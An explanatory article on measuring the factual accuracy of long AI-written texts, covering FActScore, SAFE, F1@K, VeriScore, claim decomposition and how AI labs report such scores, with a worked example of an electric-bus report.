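# Measuring long AI-written texts fact by fact: FActScore, its successors, and what they miss in synthesis and analysis

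## Why check a long text fact by fact?

Fact-by-fact evaluation measures how accurate a long text is. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, checks each one against a body of evidence, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers use it mostly on the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these systems write fluent paragraphs that mix true and false statements. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, a score tested on short biographies.

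An *atomic fact* is a short statement containing one piece of information. A *claim* is any statement, atomic or not, that an evaluator takes from a text to check. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" can serve as one claim, but it contains two atomic facts, and a checker could find one right and the other wrong. Splitting a text into claims is called *decomposition*.

### Where a single verdict fails

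A short answer, such as the name of a capital city, can be marked right or wrong as a whole. A biography is harder to judge because even a single sentence can contain both true and false claims. Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged about 155 words and about 35 atomic facts, with 4.4 facts per sentence. About 40% of sentences contained both facts that Wikipedia supported and facts that it did not.

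Suppose a biography contains 35 facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that it contains no errors is 0.95³⁵, or about 0.17. With a single true-or-false verdict on the whole text, about five out of six such biographies would fail, just as a completely invented one would.

Earlier researchers handled partly supported text in two ways. Some gave it a third label, but people disagree about what "partly" should cover. Others passed a text only if the evidence supported everything in it. Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies that both get zero under this strict rule, although Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other. Counting atomic facts shows this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the two systems that wrote the biographies.

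An error can be as small as one word. In one biography from the same study, the search-assisted chatbot Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year. According to Wikipedia, he was its Pitcher of the Week. A reader needs to discard only that fact.

### What word-overlap scores measure

The wrong award differs from the right one by a single word, which is a problem for the older way of scoring text automatically, counting the words a machine's text shares with a human-written reference. The standard tool is ROUGE (Lin, 2004), which was designed for judging summaries. One variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the machine's text *m* words and the reference *n* words, the usual balanced score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which runs from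 0 to 1.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect false answers, gives two examples of how scoring by shared words can misjudge an answer. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the reference and the model's answer, and researchers commonly count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3. One question asks how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had. The reference answer is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". They share one word, so the wrong answer scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 and passes. Another question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model answers with a correct twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with "1813". That answer fails because it scores 2/(12 + 1), about 0.15.

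The same study compared ROUGE and a language model judge with human verdicts on 200 answers. Agreement with people was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the model. The researchers picked cases on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. Still, earlier work on longer texts suggests a similar pattern.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A summarising system wrote instead that a UKIP leader named Nigel Goldsmith had been elected mayor. That summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, when single words were compared. An accurate summary scored 66.7, so ROUGE ranked these two correctly. Over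 500 articles, though, ROUGE scores had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.13 with human judgments of whether a summary was factual (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, 0 none). BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context instead of their spelling, did no better, at 0.12. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of factuality evaluation, also warns that a text can score high on either kind of similarity and still be false.

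Word overlap is an even worse measure for longer answers, because good answers to an open question can have few words in common. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested this on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They copied each question five times and submitted that as the answer. On the validation questions, this scored a ROUGE-L of 20.0 out of 100, ahead of two real question-answering systems at 16.1 and 18.5. Their own system scored 24.4, higher than the human-written answers at 21.2. But when they showed people both, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% preferred the system's.

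All of these systems are old, and today's models write far better, but the flaw in the score remains. Overlap measures how closely a text resembles a reference text, which records one way of answering.

### Evidence, precision and recall

Fact-by-fact evaluation replaces the reference text with an *evidence source*, a body of text used to check each claim. This might be Wikipedia, a set of web search results, or the papers that a report cites. The *verifier* decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It can be a person, but it is usually a language model because of cost. A *model judge* is a language model used to score or compare texts. A verifier answers a narrow question about one claim and one body of evidence, while a model judge may have to rate something as broad as the insight in a whole report.

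Min and colleagues deliberately chose the word "supported", which is weaker than "true". They ask only whether a particular source that the reader has reason to trust backs the fact. In one case, a biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. The checkers marked this as unsupported because Wikipedia's page on Faye does not mention the film and its page on the film does not mention Faye. These omissions are decent evidence of an error, but a fuller source could have changed the verdict.

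Once the verdicts are in, there are two different shares to compute:

- *Factual precision* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the text.
- *Factual recall* is the number of facts that the text should contain and does, divided by the number that it should contain.

In an invented example, a report on whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones makes 20 claims. The evidence supports 18 of them, so the report's factual precision is 90%. Before reading it, a transport expert listed 12 facts that any useful report on the question would need. Six of the supported claims are on that list, so factual recall is 50%. If the report were cut to two supported claims, both on the list, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 2/12, or 17%.

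Min and colleagues note that FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts the text should include.

### Facts, coverage and analysis

The city council that ordered the invented bus report wants correct facts, coverage of what matters to its decision, and sound synthesis and analysis. A report can have any one of these without the others, and one sentence from the bus report for each is enough to show the difference.

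A correct fact: "The electric buses cost €500,000 each." A verifier with the price list can settle this in a moment.

Factual precision does not measure coverage, which is whether a report includes the facts its readers need. For example, a council can't plan its bus routes without knowing that the buses run 150 kilometres on one charge in January, compared with 250 in June. This fact is as easy to check as any other, but a report that left it out could still be correct in every line, and its factual precision would not drop.

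An analytical text might say, "The buses would save the most fuel on the 200-kilometre routes, but they cannot finish those routes in January without recharging, so the city should start with shorter routes and expect to save less than the manufacturer predicts." The writer has combined route lengths, winter range and fuel savings to draw a conclusion that may not appear in any of the source documents. Such a conclusion is an *inferential claim*. *Synthesis* means combining several sources into a statement about what they show together, and *analytical depth* is how far a text goes beyond reporting facts to compare, explain, weigh and conclude.

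Factual precision measures the first of these wants and factual recall partly measures the second, but neither was designed to measure the third. This matters little for a short biography, since readers mostly want correct facts about the person. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they consist of specific statements that leave little room for debate.

### Deep research reports

People now often ask AI systems for a *deep research report*, a long, cited report that the system writes after many rounds of searching and reading. The systems differ in speed, citation style and intended use, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds them converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise. What a system reads in one round changes what it searches for in the next.

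Such reports became widely available in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described a ChatGPT feature that would draw on hundreds of online sources and deliver a report at the level of a research analyst within tens of minutes. All ChatGPT Plus subscribers had access before the end of February. Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer comparable products. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 150,000 real queries from a single service, Qwen DeepResearch. About 37% concerned science and technology and 17% the economy and business, areas where people tend to act on what they read.

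Fan and colleagues also generated 100 reports with each of four commercial systems. Average length ranged from about 1,200 tokens for Perplexity to 9,200 for Google's Gemini (a token is a word or part of a word), and the average number of pairs of a claim and a cited source ranged from 25 to 117. If each claim again has a 95% chance of being correct, a report with 110 claims would be free of error about once in 280 attempts, so a single verdict of right or wrong would fail almost every report. Overlap scores don't help either, because they need a reference text, and *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) notes that reports of this sort have no unique one and vary widely in content, structure and style. Evaluators therefore check these reports claim by claim.

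But people order such a report mostly for the third of these wants. Someone who only needs the price of a bus can look it up. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty for these systems is now reconciling sources, organising the material and keeping the synthesis logically consistent, rather than finding scattered facts. One failure the paper describes is overlooking a conflict between sources and relying on whichever appeared early or prominently. In the bus report, the system might find the manufacturer's range of 250 kilometres first, cite it correctly, and never weigh it against another city's winter measurements. A verifier that checks the claim against the cited brochure will still find it supported.

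*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) names much the same demands: multi-step reasoning and reconciling conflicting evidence. For literature surveys, *DeepSurvey* (2026) argues that automatic systems put too much weight on coverage and presentation, and that a survey without depth probably just repeats what its readers already know. Fan and colleagues take a similar view of reports that list facts without reasoning about them, so their evaluation scores comprehensiveness, insight and factual support separately.

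Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine, every page can be traced to its source, and every factual check succeeds. But its central judgment about what caused the events only repeats one secondary author. Nobody has gone back to the primary documents that count against that judgment, or explained why the author's generalisation fits this case. This flaw is neither a hallucination nor a citation error, and it would not lower a fact-level score. Jing's case is a thought experiment, so it shows that such reports are possible but not how common they are.

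If 95% of the claims in a deep research report are supported, that is evidence that its facts are correct, but the evidence is only as good as the decomposition into claims and the verifier that checks them. The score gives no information about the facts that the report leaves out. It is less clear whether the score is informative about synthesis and analysis. It could be if systems that get their facts right also tend to reason well, or if decomposition keeps the inferential claims intact and the verifier can judge them.

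## How do FActScore and its successors compute a score?

FActScore takes an average twice. For each text, an evaluator works out what share of the atomic facts the evidence source supports. The model's score is the mean of those shares over the prompts that it answered. If a text *y* contains *N* atomic facts and the source supports *S* of them, then

*f*(*y*) = *S*/*N*

FActScore = the mean of *f*(*y*) over all answered prompts

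Suppose a model is asked for three biographies. It writes one with 10 facts, 9 of them supported, and a second with 40 facts, 20 of them supported. It declines to write the third. Its FActScore is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.70. Pooling all 50 facts would give 29/50, or 0.58, but FActScore gives each biography equal weight regardless of length. The refusal is left out of the calculation, so if the model had also declined to write the second biography, its score would have been 0.90. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

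They also state three assumptions behind the formula:

- Whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute.
- Every fact is equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

### Splitting and checking by hand

Counting every fact equally gives odd results within a single sentence. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, do the first round of splitting by imitating worked examples. One example splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight facts. Three of them describe the same job: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the pilot for Apollo 11, and that this was in 1969. Another fact, that he is retired, counts as much as the fact that he was the pilot for Apollo 11. A biography that gave him the wrong job would get three facts wrong through one mistake. Researchers disagree about how finely to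 split a text, but the formula is the same for any list of facts.

For its human study, FActScore used 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over four groups of nationalities and five levels of fame. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, each wrote a biography of every person. Freelance editors then corrected the machine's splitting of the text into facts, breaking up facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group of freelancers, who had named fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test, checked each fact against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

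A fact could be irrelevant because it depended on an earlier mistake. For example, one biography of Ylona Garcia said she appeared in a certain television series. The checkers found no support for this, so they marked the next fact, that the series is a TV show, as irrelevant. Facts could also be irrelevant because the whole passage was about the wrong person. When asked about John Estes, one system described an actor called William Estes.

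InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These results for systems from 2022 and 2023 are now of historical interest only, but how they were calculated still matters for reading any such score. Averaged over all 183 requests, 64.9% of PerplexityAI's output was supported, 11.1% was unsupported and 14.8% was irrelevant, and the remaining 9.3% were refusals. Dividing 64.9% by 90.7%, the share of requests it answered, gives 71.5%. Irrelevant facts therefore lower the score exactly as unsupported ones do. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI to about 85% and ChatGPT to only about 65%, so much of what looked like inaccuracy in PerplexityAI was material copied from search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about.

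The scores also depended heavily on how famous the person was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is because a person's nationality and profession tend to come first and appear often in training data, and because an early error can lead to later ones. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since it gave one for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

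The study also tested the assumptions on a small scale. Two checkers labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements came from facts that people could reasonably argue over, and only 21% were plain mistakes. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but the page credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing the metal detector decades earlier. Wikipedia also occasionally contradicted itself. It gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

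Wikipedia also leaves out true facts, which can then be marked as unsupported. The team searched the web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support for three. With a sample of 30, the true share could easily be two or three times as high, or much lower. Still, most of the unsupported facts seem to have been real errors, at least for this kind of text.

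### The automatic estimator

At $4 a biography, checking by hand is too expensive for routine use. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator that does each step by machine:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts.
2. A search program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model receives the passages, then the fact, then the question "True or False?"
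4. The estimator counts the facts that the model calls true and divides by the total.

Some variants add a second check, in which another model hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates how probable the hidden token is, given the evidence. If the average probability is too low, the fact fails. The combined variant accepts a fact only when it passes both checks. This helps when a verifier relies on prior associations instead of the evidence. For example, the first check passed the unsupported fact that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second rejected it because a passage described him as a Canadian architect.

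The summary of the paper gives the estimator's error rate as less than 2%. This is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimated score of a *system* and its human score. The share of individual facts that the estimator gets wrong is a different and larger number. The gaps for the four variants that use retrieval and a language model were:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
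|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA with the second check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT with the second check | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

(LLaMA is an open model from Meta, here in a version trained to follow instructions.)

None of the four variants keeps its error below 2 points for all three systems. Staying below 2 requires using LLaMA with the second check for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, then switching to either LLaMA or ChatGPT without the second check for PerplexityAI. Only someone who already has the human scores could make that choice, and an estimator is meant to make those scores unnecessary. Based on this table, it is fair to expect an error on a new system of up to about 7 points with the steadiest variant and up to 17 with the worst. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the best variant depends on the system, and they advise users to try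 two of them.

The gap can also be small when many verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 facts are supported, a verifier that wrongly accepts 10 of the others and makes no other mistakes gives a score of 70%. One that makes 10 mistakes in each direction gives the correct score of 60%, despite making twice as many mistakes. Similarly, in the study, ChatGPT was better than LLaMA with the second check at spotting unsupported facts in all three sets of biographies, but its mistakes were more often in favour of "supported", so its overall scores were further off for two of the three systems.

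These problems matter less when the scores are used to rank systems. The team ran two variants on 6,500 biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models and 500 written by people, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Having people check the same biographies would have cost $26,000.

But scores with a correlation of 0.99 can still differ widely in level. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) lists both sets of scores for ten of those models. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on one variant and 59.9% on the other, for the same biographies. The order at the top also changed, with GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT by 1.5 points on the first variant and behind it by half a point on the second.

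Lage and Ostermann wanted a version of FActScore that anyone could run, because the original depends on commercial models for splitting and the first LLaMA weights are no longer easy to get. They used openly available models instead, Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the facts. Their scores correlated at over 0.99 with those of both original variants but were lower for every model. GPT-4 dropped to 50.1%, so the same 500 biographies have FActScores of 73, 60 and 50, depending on the software. A published FActScore means little without the names of the splitter and the verifier, and scores from two papers can be safely compared only if both used the same ones.

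### Where FActScore stops

FActScore illustrates its own limits with a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but low factual recall. Every statement in the biography is accurate. It describes how her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, how her half-brother became king, and how she lived with being declared illegitimate. The opening sentence calls her Queen of England, but the biography never explains how she got back into the succession and took the throne, which is the most important thing that happened to her.

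Min and colleagues also say the score does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, or where the sources often conflict. They add that it may not suit human writing that deceives on purpose or by implication. Most deep research reports fall under at least one of these exclusions, since people tend to request them on questions where the sources disagree.

FActScore also includes a small test beyond biographies. ChatGPT summarised ten papers on natural language processing, and the summaries were checked against a collection of papers in that field. The human score was 66.2% and the estimate was 73.6%. This gap of 7.4 points is similar to those for biographies, but ten summaries are too few for a firm conclusion, and a summary of one paper, like a biography, is mostly a list of specific statements about one subject.

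### SAFE and LongFact

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper from a team at Google DeepMind, extended the method to other subjects. Its questions come from LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4. DailyAI describes LongFact as 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each calling for a long answer. Some prompts ask about an object, such as a person or place, and others about a concept. The paper's method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia as its source of evidence.

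Moving to web search creates a problem that FActScore does not have. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore's splitter produced the claim that *his* notable film credits include *The Game*. This is good enough if the verifier looks only at Flaherty's own page, but a search engine can't tell who "he" is. SAFE therefore has more steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, with instructions taken almost unchanged from FActScore.
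2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the text around it, for instance by replacing "his" with "Lanny Flaherty's". This is *decontextualisation*.
3. It decides whether the claim is relevant to the question, and drops it if not. If the question is about the Eiffel Tower, a claim that the Nile is in Egypt goes.
4. It writes search queries, reads the results, and reasons over several rounds about whether they support the claim.

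The researchers compared SAFE with human ratings of about 16,000 facts, and VentureBeat reported that the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than human raters. Based on these results, the researchers wrote that language models can reach "superhuman rating performance".

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared this to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the test would need expert fact-checkers and more detail about who the human raters were.

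*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) points out that the DeepMind team tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The raters were therefore the freelancers described above, who had some claim to be fact-checkers and earned $15 to $25 an hour. Their instructions told them to ignore everything outside Wikipedia and to mark a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia lacked it, while SAFE could search the whole web. When SAFE found support on another site for a fact that Wikipedia omits, it may well have been right about the world, but the human rater had also done the job correctly. We therefore can't tell how much of SAFE's 76 out of 100 reflects skill and how much reflects access to more evidence.

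So the result is good evidence that a cheap automatic checker can match or beat careful freelancers on biographies, where much of the work is looking things up, but weak evidence about anything else. According to Song and colleagues, the DeepMind team scored models only on the prompts about objects, and for six of the 38 topics, including philosophy and medicine, these were mostly questions about who somebody was. LongFact covers many more fields than FActScore, but its prompts often call for biographies too.

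Song and colleagues also tested SAFE's relevance step, which is meant to remove padding, on a small sample of five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one case, the question asked which castles were especially beautiful, and SAFE removed the answer's claim about when Castello Maniace in Sicily was built. The relevance step can therefore change which facts count.

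### F1@K

The DeepMind team also tried to mend FActScore's blindness to missing facts. Ordinary factual recall needs a list of what a text should contain, and nobody has such a list for 2,280 open questions. The team used a number instead. *K* is how many supported claims a text needs for full recall. If a text contains *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them:

precision *P* = *S*/*N*

recall *R* = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

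F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. With *K* = 64, a short answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 18/64, or 0.28, and an F1@K of 0.43. A long answer with 64 supported claims out of 80 has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1, and an F1@K of 0.89. The long answer scores much higher on F1@K, even though its precision is lower and it contains 16 unsupported claims to the short answer's 2.

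As long as a text has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), which has the same form as the ROUGE-L score for word overlap. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*N* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the short answer above, this threshold is 18/84, or about 21%, so adding a claim with a one-in-four chance of being supported would raise the expected score. Past *K* supported claims, recall can't rise, so only precision can improve the score.

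The score therefore depends heavily on *K*, which has no natural value. Song and colleagues, who adopted the formula, set *K* separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. That gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The same answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.69 at *K* = 32, 0.78 at *K* = 26, and 0.95 at *K* = 11. Because the median comes from the models in the comparison, adding a few models whose answers contain many claims can lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to express how sure they are, instead uses the median number of *supported* claims. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same *K*.

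Length can also decide which of two real models scores higher. On short, up-to-date questions, where *K* was only 4, the evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Haiku still got the higher score because it made 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o made 3.4. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o's were short and to the point, while Haiku's added background. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, but any model that answers a brief question briefly would be at the same disadvantage.

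More important for long reports, this recall term counts supported claims without considering which facts they cover. The invented bus report contained only half of the facts on the expert's list, but it had 18 supported claims, so with *K* at 18 its recall in F1@K would be 100%. Replacing a supported claim about the buses' winter range with one about the colour of their seats would not change the score. Unlike FActScore, F1@K penalises a text for being too short, so it might help a little with the biography of Mary I by favouring a fuller account. But a fuller account could just as well add her godparents and her favourite card games, and stop at the same point in her life.

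### VeriScore

The methods described so far try to check everything in a text. This is fairly easy for biographies, but an answer that explains something will also contain comparisons, advice and opinions. One answer that Song and colleagues examined says that betacyanin, a plant pigment, is like a superhero cape. SAFE extracted this as a claim and searched for evidence. The model then loses points for a comparison that was not meant as a fact.

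Song and colleagues' metric, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable claims*, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one event and therefore one claim, though it contains three parts that could each be wrong. The splitter's instructions exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions and advice. If a sentence contains only such material, the splitter writes that it has no verifiable claim.

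The splitter processes the text one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the question if there is one. This context lets it fill in names and dates as it extracts claims, so it doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. Each claim then serves as a Google search query, and the verifier receives only the titles, links and snippets of up to ten results. It accepts a claim if the results support every part and contradict none. The final score is the average F1@K for each kind of question.

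The number of claims left to check varies a lot with the type of text, roughly as one would hope. In GPT-4's answers, the splitter extracted 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, 0.9 from general conversation and 0.03 from short stories.

Three human raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. That figure probably overstates the advantage. The raters had to pick the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is built to produce. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time, and that step might have removed some irrelevant claims. Still, many of SAFE's claims were poor by any standard, such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV."

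VeriScore's checking stage worked less well. When people labelled 320 of the extracted claims by hand, using the same search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% open. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as "unsupported", so most unsupported claims are ones that ten search extracts were not enough to settle, and only a few are known errors. Some of the unsettled claims need evidence from many documents, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. A low VeriScore can therefore mean either that a text is wrong or that its claims are hard to look up.

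Restricting the score to verifiable claims helps with texts that argue, because it stops an evaluator from marking advice as false, but it also leaves the advice unscored. VeriScore's instructions exclude suggestions and hypotheticals. The bus report's recommendation to start with the shorter routes is a suggestion based on a hypothetical, so the report could recommend the opposite and get the same score.

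VeriScore has nonetheless become a common starting point for research. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster metric on VeriScore because it suits more kinds of text than FActScore or SAFE. Cost is also a concern, since Song and colleagues paid over $1,000 to evaluate 400 answers with commercial models before they trained smaller ones to do the work. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

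### What the laboratories report

Companies that build language models publish test results for new releases in documents often called system cards or model cards. Some of these mention FActScore and LongFact, but the names can refer to something quite different from the published methods.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results under both names, using the prompts from the two tests but OpenAI's own scoring procedure. OpenAI's model o3 lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt. It then checks them in groups of ten, with the full answer for context and up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors, so lower is better. The score has no *K* or recall term.

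OpenAI found that the reasoning version of GPT-5, with web access, had error rates of 0.7% on LongFact's questions about concepts, 0.8% on its questions about objects, and 1.0% on FActScore's biographies. The older o3, also with web access, had error rates of 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7%. Without web access, the error rates on the biographies rose to 3.7% for GPT-5 and 24.2% for o3.

GPT-5 is much more factually accurate than ChatGPT was in 2023, but its 1.0% error rate is not equivalent to a FActScore of 99%. It can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 58% because the two studies count errors differently. In the 2023 study, a fact failed unless Wikipedia supported it. In OpenAI's procedure, o3 calls a claim false when it finds evidence against it, and unsure when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI does not say how it counts unsure claims, which can change the error rate a lot. Of the 320 claims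 that VeriScore's raters labelled, 2.8% were contradicted and 45% were unsupported in the wider sense, and a report could legitimately give either number as the error rate. The gap would be smaller for a model that can open web pages and search again, but nobody can work out how much smaller from the published figures.

Another comparison in the same document is more informative about everyday use. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for errors in the answers. Human checkers agreed with this grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI reports that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning model were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3. It also reports the number of correct claims per answer (7.2 and 7.7, respectively),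 which is close to what FActScore recommended. These counts show that GPT-5's lower error rate is not mainly the result of claiming much less.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used FActScore in a similar way. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes it as a set of 500 biography questions, answered with web search, for which a lower score is better. According to VentureBeat, Grok 4.1 scored 2.97%, down from 9.89% for the earlier version. Under the original definition, a FActScore of 2.97% would mean that nearly every fact in the biographies lacked support. Anyone who meets the name in a company's document has to check which way the scale runs.

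These tests are less visible in later documents. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short-answer questions, and referred readers to the original card for the newer tests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from 2026, has a section on factuality, but its list of public benchmarks includes neither FActScore nor LongFact. The list leaves out xAI's internal tests. The guide *Honesty & Hallucinations* shows results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from 2026, on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, factual questions in twelve languages, and questions with false premises. Google has developed its own suite, the FACTS Leaderboard. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, by Hacks/Hackers, presents the suite's four parts as a broader alternative to tests like FActScore.

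This is only a handful of documents, and laboratories may well run claim-by-claim checks that they don't publish under these names. Short questions have the advantage of one agreed answer each, which avoids disputes over how to split a text into claims and leaves little room for a verifier to be lenient. But they can't show whether errors become more common later in a text, as Min and colleagues found in 2023, and a deep research report runs to thousands of words.

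## What counts as one fact, and does the splitting change the score?

Suppose the bus report says that a neighbouring city bought 40 electric buses from a Polish manufacturer in 2023, and only the year is wrong. One splitter might turn this sentence into three claims:

- The city bought 40 electric buses.
- A Polish manufacturer made them.
- The city bought them in 2023.

Two of the three are right, so the sentence scores 67%. Another splitter might produce five claims: the city bought buses, the buses are electric, there are 40 of them, their manufacturer is Polish, and the purchase happened in 2023. Four of the five are right, so the sentence scores 80%. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole, the sentence counts as one false claim and scores 0%.

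The definition of an atomic fact doesn't determine which score is correct, because "one piece of information" has no fixed size. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The obvious split is one claim per state, but a splitter could also extract that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. Because the process "lacks a clear endpoint", they don't require a good claim to be small.

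Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, turned to philosophy to decide where splitting should stop. For Bertrand Russell, an atomic fact was a property of one thing or a relation between things. The team split 21 example sentences by hand on this principle and had a language model imitate them, but the model still didn't split sentences as far as the principle requires. When a test sentence said that Alfred Hitchcock passed away on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, none of the methods the team tried separated the month from the year or produced the bare claim that he had died.

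### The same biographies, split seven ways

Wanner and colleagues also measured how much the splitter affects FActScore. They took the 6,000 machine-written biographies from Min and colleagues' comparison of twelve language models, split them into claims in seven ways, and checked every list with the same verifier.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average score (%) | GPT-4 (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
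|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 34.9 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| Prompt with the Russell-inspired examples | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
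| PredPatt, a program that splits by grammar | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The averages run from 24.1% to 35.3%, but the lowest comes from PredPatt, a splitter that often garbled the text. It produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's two degrees, and only 86% of its claims followed from the sentences they came from. Among the six methods that prompt a language model, the averages differ by at most 2.3 points. The method with the most claims produces more than twice as many as the one with the fewest, yet both average 33.0%.

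This effect is much smaller than in the bus sentence, where finer splitting increased the number of true parts but not the number of false ones. Over a whole biography, it increases both, so much of the effect on the score can cancel out.

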